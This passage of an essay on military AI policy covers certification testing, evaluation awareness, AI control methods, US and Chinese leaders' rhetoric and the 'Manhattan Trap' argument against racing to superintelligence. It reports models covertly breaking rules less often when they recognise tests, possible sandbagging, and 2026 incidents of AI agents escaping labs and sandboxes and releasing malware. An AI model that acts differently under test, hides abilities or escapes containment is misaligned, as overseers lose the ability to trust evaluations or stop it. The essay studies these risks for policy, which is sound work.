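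That goes further than the 2023 directive. But the memorandum's definition of AI incident response covers only degraded performance and lost or leaked data, from causes such as malfunctions and attacks. It does not obviously cover an agent that performs extremely well at a task nobody ordered.

Another clause in NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Otherwise, a supplier that objected to a war could switch off the army's software in the middle of it. The clause strengthens the "always" half of the always/never problem. In July 2026, though, OpenAI ended its agents' activity by shutting down its own models. If a military ran a purchased model on these terms and the model escaped, the company that knew it best could not shut it down.

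Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December.

Other American orders from 2026 have made it easier to move from testing to use. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* covers a 28 September order on anti-drone weapons. Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using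 the weapon, and officials will give interim approval when tests suggest that the danger is low or manageable.

The Pentagon also plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its planners wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a more realistic test than a trial on a range, but a failure in combat does damage before anyone can learn from it.

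A Pentagon instruction on software requires programmers to treat code written by AI as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-written change to functions critical to safety or security, and reviewers are to look for vulnerabilities, logical errors and subtle bugs. The rule is meant to catch mistakes, but it also offers some protection against a misaligned system, because a reviewer who finds a vulnerability would fix it whether the AI had introduced it by accident or on purpose.

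America's allies use much the same language. NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Its six principles include "reliability", which calls for well-defined uses and testing within them, and "governability", which calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The principles closely follow those the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Certification goes through existing NATO and national procedures. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence's more detailed 2024 directive is titled *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*.

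### From a specification to a certificate

An invented example illustrates the method behind these documents. A navy wants a drone that shoots down hostile drones over a harbour. It first specifies that the drone must attack only unmanned aircraft, and only inside a marked zone. Testers then fly the drone thousands of times, with decoys, bad weather and jamming, and estimate a failure rate from how often it attacks something it shouldn't. Engineers add a shut-off that lets the operator cancel an attack and makes the drone break off if it loses contact. Officials compare the estimated failure rate with what they consider acceptable and certify the drone for use in harbours. If the software changes, testing resumes.

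Suppose 3,000 test flights produce no failures. If each flight fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record over n flights is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05.

A drone that failed more than about once in 1,000 flights would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing all 3,000 flights without a failure. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 flights are too few to show it. If the navy flies 10,000 missions a year, it must still allow for as many as ten wrongful attacks a year.

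The shut-off further lowers the number of wrongful attacks. An operator who uses it to stop nine failures in ten would reduce ten wrongful attacks to one. That calculation fails if the jamming that confuses the drone also cuts its link to the operator.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 also depends on the drone behaving over the harbour as it did on the test range. The Department of Defense acknowledges this when it asks for reliability "under realistic conditions". For a conventional drone, testers can get fairly close to those conditions by copying the weather, the targets and the enemy's tricks. They have a different problem if the system can tell when it is being tested and acts differently then.

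### When the system recognises the test

Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models records from 61 datasets and asked them to identify the tests. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the human comparison group scored 92 percent.

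A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined this by training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding information from the user. In tests across more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often when they identified the situation as a test. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

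Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released the same month. In about 13 percent of conversations with an automated tester, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its behaviour got worse in some cases.

If a system behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, only the trials it did not recognise are evidence of how it will behave in use. If it again completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognised 90 percent of them, 300 remain, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. At 99 percent, 30 remain and the limit is about 1 in 10. At 99.9 percent, only three remain, and the true failure rate could be above 60 percent. More tests of the same kind help only in proportion to the share that the system fails to recognise. Testers don't know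 that share, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The Apollo and Anthropic results come from models more than a year old and from tests designed to tempt them. There is also evidence that recognising a test can make a model behave worse. Claude Mythos 5 released its malicious software package on the real internet in 2026 after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. This could be a particular problem for armed forces, which constantly run exercises on the equipment they would use in a war. An AI system that has been through thousands of simulated attacks might treat a real one as another exercise.

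### Whether the reliability approach is good enough

Loss of control is probably a reliability problem for most of the systems that armed forces now use. An interceptor that steers towards a radar echo cannot detect that it is being tested, and neither can a program that sorts satellite photographs. Their failures are malfunctions, and counting those failures is the right way to study them.

The approach also creates enforceable duties. An inspector can check whether three officials signed an approval or whether a shut-off works, and a contractor's product can fail a test. Nobody yet knows how to certify that a system has the right goals, so a rule requiring this would be hard to enforce and could easily be met on paper alone.

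Ordinary reliability engineering might have prevented some of the incidents of 2026. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert about agents in the ExploitGym tests and let the run continue. Anthropic told its models that they were offline when they were not. A good safety inspector would have objected to both without any theory of the agents' goals.

The objection is that this approach is weakest for the systems most likely to escape. A measured failure rate is a poor guide to the risk if the system is trying to get past the safeguards, and a shut-off that worked in a thousand drills may have been tested only on a system with no reason to avoid it. "Acceptable levels" is a workable standard for a drone that occasionally hits the wrong boat, because the navy can count the errors and fix the drone. An escape by a very capable system might leave no chance to fix anything, so even one escape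 per 1,000 deployments could be far too many.

The rules, including the directive, also tend to exclude the newest systems. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems under a common framework, but Basumallik and colleagues note that these assessments are not due until January 2028. Systems with fewer than 500 users in a year, or used only for research and testing, do not count as major, though some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

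Engineers can deal with part of this problem by assuming the worst about the system, an approach that researchers at Redwood Research call AI control. The researchers tell a model to misbehave, for instance by hiding a flaw in a program it is writing, and measure how often their monitoring catches it. The result doesn't depend on whether the model would have misbehaved unprompted, so it matters much less if the model can recognise a test. However, the model has to try its hardest when told to misbehave, and it might hold back to hide its abilities.

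### Documents that treat AI as a possible actor

Some official and semi-official writing does consider an AI that acts for itself. *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which Jim Mitre and Joel Predd wrote for RAND in 2025, lists these problems:

- a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives one country a decisive advantage
- broader shifts in national power
- non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction
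- artificial entities with agency of their own
- instability between states as they compete.

Most of the defence documents leave out the fourth problem, a system with agency of its own. Such a system is a possible opponent, and a government facing one would need intelligence and a strategy as well as test results. Mitre and Predd argue that a sensible strategy has to deal with all five problems because nobody knows which ones will arise. They do not claim that systems with agency are coming.

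The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, only partly treats loss of control as a reliability problem. It classes both as risks from malfunctions but discusses them under separate headings. The report appeared in February, before that summer's incidents. Its contributors thought that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and they disagreed about how likely it was. They also warned that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This warning challenges any policy that relies on testing before use, but the report has no authority over armed forces.

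In the United States, the defence authorisation act for 2026 comes closest to making an official body responsible for loss of control. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and reducing the risks of advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve AGI". It must also propose technical and other guardrails, but Congress described their purpose as keeping appropriate human decision-making and preventing misuse. That doesn't clearly cover an AI that acts without anyone misusing it.

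A separate section requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly for the 2027 bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Both measures would help Congress restrain officials who want to delegate too much to machines.

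Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the steering committee will achieve much unless its senior members take a personal interest. Congress gave it no staff or budget and requires it to meet only once every three months. It was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, but by the end of June no public document showed that it had been. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, after the committees that oversee the Pentagon change hands. Democrats won both houses in November and take control on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

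## How American and Chinese leaders speak of AI they might not control

Defence officials write the rules for weapons, but political leaders decide what their countries build and how fast. Critics say these leaders habitually treat AI as a weapon or a prize that will obey whoever gets it first. A leader who thinks this way has no reason to ask how an AI escaping control would affect deterrence. The criticism mostly fits the American executive branch, but it fits Congress much less well. It fits the Chinese government's actions better than its statements.

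### A race to own something

In 2024, a congressional commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI the top of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commissioners expected AGI systems to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The word "usurp" suggests seizing power, yet they also wrote of "racing to and acquiring" these systems, as if they were ordinary military equipment. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, and he invoked the space race.

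The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for developing AI that might escape control. Before the first atomic test, its physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. They could do this because a bomb follows known physics, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for an AI system's goals.

The Trump administration made winning the AI race its official policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in the White House press release that winning was "non-negotiable".

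The plan contains one passage about control, which calls for investment in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, places this call "at the heart" of the plan. That overstates its prominence, since it is one of 15 headings in the first pillar. The White House explained that engineers often cannot say why a model produced a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. So officials wanted more control partly to use AI more widely.

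In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, though the mission was much narrower than the AGI project the commission had wanted.

Trump spoke more directly about the danger in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Asked on 10 September whether AI itself worried him, Trump said no. ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’* reports that he worried instead about losing the AI race, which he thought would leave the country "in a very bad position". He thought the United States was about a year ahead of China. Three days later, in Ireland, he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces"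 who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On 14 September he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to the headline of a New York Times report from that day, cited by Rendall and colleagues, Trump thought a smart president was all it took to rein in AI.

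Other Republicans made similar arguments. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as saying that rushed regulation would lose the race to China, which would be "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". That preference makes sense only if the robots obey the country that built them, since an American robot that nobody controlled would probably be closer to Americans than a Chinese one.

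By November Trump had softened his tone. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November in which he said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required careful management. He also opposed "anything to control or stifle" it. He now calls AI of any ability "SI", for superintelligence. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent was talking about what leaders allow an AI to do, which matters only while they can still control it.

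### The warnings in Congress

Members of Congress have talked about escape much more openly. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes lawmakers calling for new rules after an Anthropic researcher warned of AI escaping human control. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI* cites Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, who complained that powerful models were getting out of their laboratories while the companies kept racing. In July, she and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte had announced plans for the FRONTIER Act, which would set rules for deploying advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to suspend development of the most advanced AI until the government had safety rules.

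Late in the year Yassamin Ansari, another Democratic representative, went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, saying the ban couldn't wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay of 22 November by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the best-known proposal for deterring rivals from building superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

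On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI "could escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he called this a national emergency and promised to reintroduce his bill in January. Not all of his evidence concerned loss of control. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited the Medicare breach, in which an AI did act beyond its task, but also a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in Britain and disruptions to flights, banking and email. People carry out AI-assisted attacks on purpose, so those attacks are evidence of misuse and only weak evidence of whether an AI would escape.

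These warnings had not produced a law by early December. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes lawmakers returning in September with little agreement on whether to intervene.

### How Beijing describes losing control

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control in policy documents for longer, and in more detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the idea to an AI safety framework of September 2024, written under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later, they revised the framework to add that an AI's intelligence might first make a sudden "leap", and they adopted "preventing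 loss of control" as a principle. A later commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle referred to risks to human survival. The frameworks are guidance and do not legally bind companies.

Two other documents cover how to respond. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks that authorities should watch for, but a mention in a general plan gives little indication of who would do what. The regulator's joint guidelines on AI agents, from May 2026, are more practical. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also leave the final say over an agent's decisions to its users.

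CBS News reports that Xi Jinping warned explicitly of a "loss of control" over AI in June 2026. In Shanghai on 17 July he said that AI must always be under human control. China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he immediately went on to urge countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. China often makes this complaint about American restrictions, such as those on computer chips, so his talk of shared danger also supported an argument for easing them. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, used similar language in October, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in November Premier Li Qiang said humans must stay in control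 of intelligent machines and warned against a "digital iron curtain".

Diplomacy can't explain all of this, because the 2024 framework came out well before the speeches and mainly addressed Chinese developers. But when the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI on 13 September 2026, he treated it as a rival's weapon, much as many officials in Washington do. He warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

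### What the two governments do

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the most advanced AI development in September, the American and Chinese governments rejected the idea within days. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy and that European governments also refused to halt AI. Amodei had made the Chinese suspicion easy to believe, because agreeing would have meant China accepting second place. He wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down.

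Although China refuses to slow down, Rendall and colleagues do not think it is bent on racing to superintelligence yet. But Xi and Li both promote open-source AI, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of permanent human control. Chinese companies publish the weights of leading models, the files needed to run them, and a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI could stop its agents in July because they ran on its own computers. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, as Amodei has.

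The United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies examine new models before release, and mentions Trump's orders limiting regulation by the states. But the government has also acted quickly. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), which relies on anonymous officials, reports that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model, Fable, days after its release. The controls came after Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that people could get around the model's safeguards. By the end of the month, the White House was pressing for limits on the latest models more generally, and critics were objecting. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) presents the move as an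 abrupt change of policy.

Officials acted in June because they feared that the wrong people might use a powerful tool. That fits the view of AI as a weapon, since a government with this fear still assumes that the AI will do what its users tell it. The episode also counts against the idea that this administration will never put safety ahead of speed.

### Why leaders talk about AI as a possession

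Unfamiliarity is the simplest explanation. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence for this reason, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, in support. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the incidents of summer 2026 should have changed how leaders talk. They did change how some members of Congress talk, but in mid-September, weeks after OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face, Trump was still describing the dangers as "things that won't happen".

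The jobs these people hold explain some of the pattern. Congress created the U.S.-China commission to examine the security implications of economic relations with China, so its members were likely to conclude that the United States should build AGI before China does. In Beijing, the internet regulator writes about AI escaping human control, while the state security minister writes about American models. Each describes the danger their own staff work on. Neither government has a large, established ministry whose main job is to guard against AI itself. This explanation works less well for presidents, who hear from every agency and can choose which to believe.

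A third explanation is that companies encourage talk of a race because they profit from it. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that the language of an AI race could help to start one, and in 2026 he and three colleagues examined technology companies as "power brokers" in the US-China contest. Companies have a motive, since they can use a race to argue for government contracts and against regulation. One member of the 2024 commission, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta calling in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

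But the companies did not all want the same thing that autumn. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace, and Trump turned them down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he and his allies called such fears overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest is also a lobbying theory, in which leading companies exaggerate the danger so that regulation will burden smaller competitors. Both lobbying theories have the weakness that they can explain almost any statement a company makes. Amodei's own position is mixed. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wrote in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An official who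 read only that line would conclude that he put winning the race ahead of safety.

The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why great powers so often fail to "securitise" threats to humanity as a whole. Scholars say that leaders securitise an issue when they present it as a threat to survival and persuade their audience that it justifies emergency measures. Sears argued that when great powers are competing hard, warnings about a rival tend to prevail over warnings about a danger to everyone. In 1946, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to put atomic energy under international control, partly because each feared that the other would gain from the terms.

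In Washington in 2026, Sanders said that AI threatened humanity, while Johnson said that losing to China threatened every American. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once a government treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, slowing down looks like a danger. Leaders can see it this way without being ignorant or serving the companies, and the same applies in Beijing. But rivals can sometimes cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, although giving up those chemicals did not threaten either side's military position. Leaders who believe that AI will bring a decisive military advantage face a much harder choice.

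### Leaders who may know the risk and race anyway

Leaders may understand the risk but consider falling behind to be worse. All four explanations overlook this possibility because they treat the way leaders talk as a kind of failure. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the American government thinks AI is risky, but that its "number one concern" about AI and China is technological competition. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports Trump's view that winning would itself help address the risks.

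Such a leader need not be reckless. Suppose a president believes that racing would cut the chance of China getting ahead from 50 percent to 20 percent, and raise the chance of a catastrophic escape from 5 percent to 10 percent. Racing would reduce one danger by 30 percentage points and increase the other by 5, so he should race unless he thinks an escape would be more than six times as bad as falling behind. A president who had never heard of the risk of escape would also race, so the decision alone does not show how much a president knows about it.

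Leaders' actions are better evidence than their words of whether they know the risk of losing control of AI. A government that knows the risk can be expected to fund research on controlling AI and examine new models even while it races. The American government does some of both. It called for control research in 2025 and made research on steering AI systems a priority for national security agencies in June 2026. China's rules for AI agents also seem to come from officials who expect to compete and want to keep control while they do.

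This reading is more convincing for officials who wrote control into their plans than for Trump, who told reporters he had no concerns. A leader who had weighed the risk and accepted it would have little reason to say that. He might say it anyway, because admitting the danger would help the people who want him to slow down, and public remarks cannot show what he believes in private. He went from speaking of "things that won't happen" to "some bad elements", which suggests that he can change his description of the risk without changing his policy.

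## The argument that nobody wins a race to superintelligence

The president in the last example treated falling behind and losing control as separate dangers and weighed one against the other. Katzke and Futerman argue that they are linked, because whatever makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it dangerous to the state that builds it. They call this the Manhattan Trap. Their argument is an internal critique. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of people who favour a race, and try to show that those assumptions count against racing. They do not claim that superintelligence is coming, or that it would be as powerful as those people expect.

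The part about losing control can be set out in six steps (the numbering is not theirs):

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. States know this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. A system that could defeat a rival superpower could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control.
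4. Such an advantage would probably require very fast progress, and control is hardest when progress is fast.
5. Racing leaves less time and effort for safety.
6. A state that races therefore exposes itself to a threat as grave as the one it wants to escape.

Anyone who argues for a race must already accept the first two premises. A state could let its rival go first and catch up later if coming second did little military harm, and nobody would race for an advantage they didn't know about.

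The third step is nearly true by definition. A system strong enough to overcome China's armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, could probably overcome America's too. It might not attack anyone, but its builder could not stop it if it did. This step addresses how bad an escape would be, but not how likely it is.

The fourth step concerns likelihood. A winner would have to be ahead of its rivals' AI systems as well as their armies. Katzke and Futerman argue that if its AI improved gradually, rivals would see defeat coming and could spy on the project or attack it, while know-how spread across borders. A decisive lead is therefore more likely to come from a sudden jump, for instance when AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. Control methods that worked on one generation might then fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find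 new methods.

This reasoning has a gap, because rivals might only watch while a state pulled ahead over several years and tested its controls at each stage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, although they do not rule it out. An escape would be just as bad if the state moved slowly, but there would be less reason to expect one. The spread of know-how is a better reason to doubt that a state could win slowly. *Against racing to AGI* points out that in 2025 AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models.

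Some evidence supports the fifth step, that racing reduces safety, but it comes from competition between companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, presents it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. Developers had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that practice had made testing quicker, but he doubts that this explains the whole change, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Governments in a race might be more careful than these companies, or they might be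 less careful because much of their work would be secret. If racing made no difference to safety, the danger would come from building superintelligence at all, and a slow project would be just as risky.

Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, yet they conclude that its probability is "high". Their argument supports only the claim that a race raises that probability. An increase from one in a million to two in a million, for example, would hardly make the race self-defeating.

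According to this argument, losing control is the second of three barriers a state must get past to win. It would first have to avoid a war, since a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might strike data centres and chip factories while it still could. A state that avoided war and kept control of its AI would still face a problem at home, because the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how courts could enforce rulings against such people.

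### Where the argument came from

Others had made similar arguments before. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI experts, published an essay in *Time* that May titled *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, call the contest a "suicide race", in which everybody loses if anybody finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned in 2025 that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, and compared accepting such a risk to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the wartime atomic bomb project, had taken the opposite view. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

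In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues restated the case and warned that the AI itself might win the race. They put more emphasis on the evidence that an escape is likely, noting that 40 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This does not amount to predicting an escape, since developers might catch a power-seeking system and switch it off.

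### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought the danger of losing control was a reason to race. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the United States should build "a healthy lead" and be ready to "cash in" part of it for safety. A developer with no close rival could slow down when AI systems began to improve their own successors and assign more people and computers to alignment. That stage may be the most dangerous. Washington could then use its position to set up an international safety regime.

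He is right that a developer has time to stop if its nearest rival is two years behind, but probably not if the rival is two weeks behind. Some developers might use a lead this way. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is some evidence of this, though six weeks may be very short compared with the time needed to make a superintelligence safe.

The risk of war makes his plan harder to carry out. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival who understood the stakes would tolerate an American project only if it thought it could still win. In a race that close, the United States would have no spare time for safety work. A long lead would give it more time, but would also give the rival more reason to attack the project or steal from it. The argument about attack depends on the claim that a rival would dare to do so, which Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt, but the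 argument about theft is harder to answer.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that after reaching superintelligence, the United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. An American monopoly might also help a dictator at home. And the US government would have to be willing to use its lead to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. That is somewhat harsh, since the administration does support research on control, though funding research is much easier than stopping a project that is ahead.

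Aschenbrenner's argument also works better for some ways of getting a lead than for others. Restricting a rival's supply of advanced chips slows the rival without making the leader hurry, so it could give the leader more time without the drawbacks of racing. But a country whose rival is deliberately holding it back has more reason to believe that a race is under way.

### Whether there is a decisive prize

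In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. He argues that a state could dominate a nuclear power only with a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of bombs at about the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it on the real target, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could work out its chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by adding decoys, choosing its moves at random and disconnecting its command systems from other networks. One of Fearon's co-authors, Andrew Lim, suggests that nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where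 enemy submarine hunters cannot go. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a small bomb smuggled in the way drugs are.

Fearon's example is North Korea. Its population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. A country that AI had made enormously rich would face the same deterrent if it tried to invade a nuclear-armed neighbour.

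He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort another country's leaders. But he objects to treating superintelligence as able to do anything that physics allows, which he compares to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If any power is possible, he writes, there is no way to discuss policy sensibly, and racing for such powers would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

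Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Their better reply is that war could break out even if Fearon is right, because leaders who wrongly believed that their missiles were about to become useless might still fire them in a crisis.

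If Fearon is right, the main reason for racing disappears. Katzke and Futerman's argument also loses its premise, but that doesn't strengthen the case for a race. The value of winning would probably fall by more than the harm from an escape, because the obstacles Fearon describes protect one state's ability to retaliate against another, and an escaped AI might do enormous damage without disarming anybody. Fearon worries most that advanced AI will help individuals and small groups make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and an escaped system could presumably use the same knowledge. He says he has no "considered views" on AI systems that act with agency of their own.

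Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in the Lawfare essay *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that winning the race would be disappointing or dangerous whether or not Fearon is right. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner does not rule the world. It might win proxy wars easily, and if America lost the race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. But America could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

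If AGI can disable nuclear arsenals, governments will take great risks to save theirs. They might give more officers the authority to launch, or build automatic systems that fire unless somebody cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weaker state could threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. All of this raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, whoever is ahead in the AI race. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure whether AGI will be able to disable arsenals, though they note that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive and cannot be hacked directly.

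The dilemma is a good answer to the claim that winning would simply bring safety, but it does not show that winning would be worthless. Goldstein and Salib themselves expect that if AGI breaks deterrence, a winner who disarmed its rivals could dictate terms to the world. A ruthless government might think this worth the danger of getting there. Both cases in the dilemma also assume that the AI obeys its owner. If it escaped while deterrence between states still held, the winner's missiles would be of doubtful use against it. If the escaped AI could disable arsenals, it might dictate terms itself.

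### Whether a careless rival makes restraint pointless

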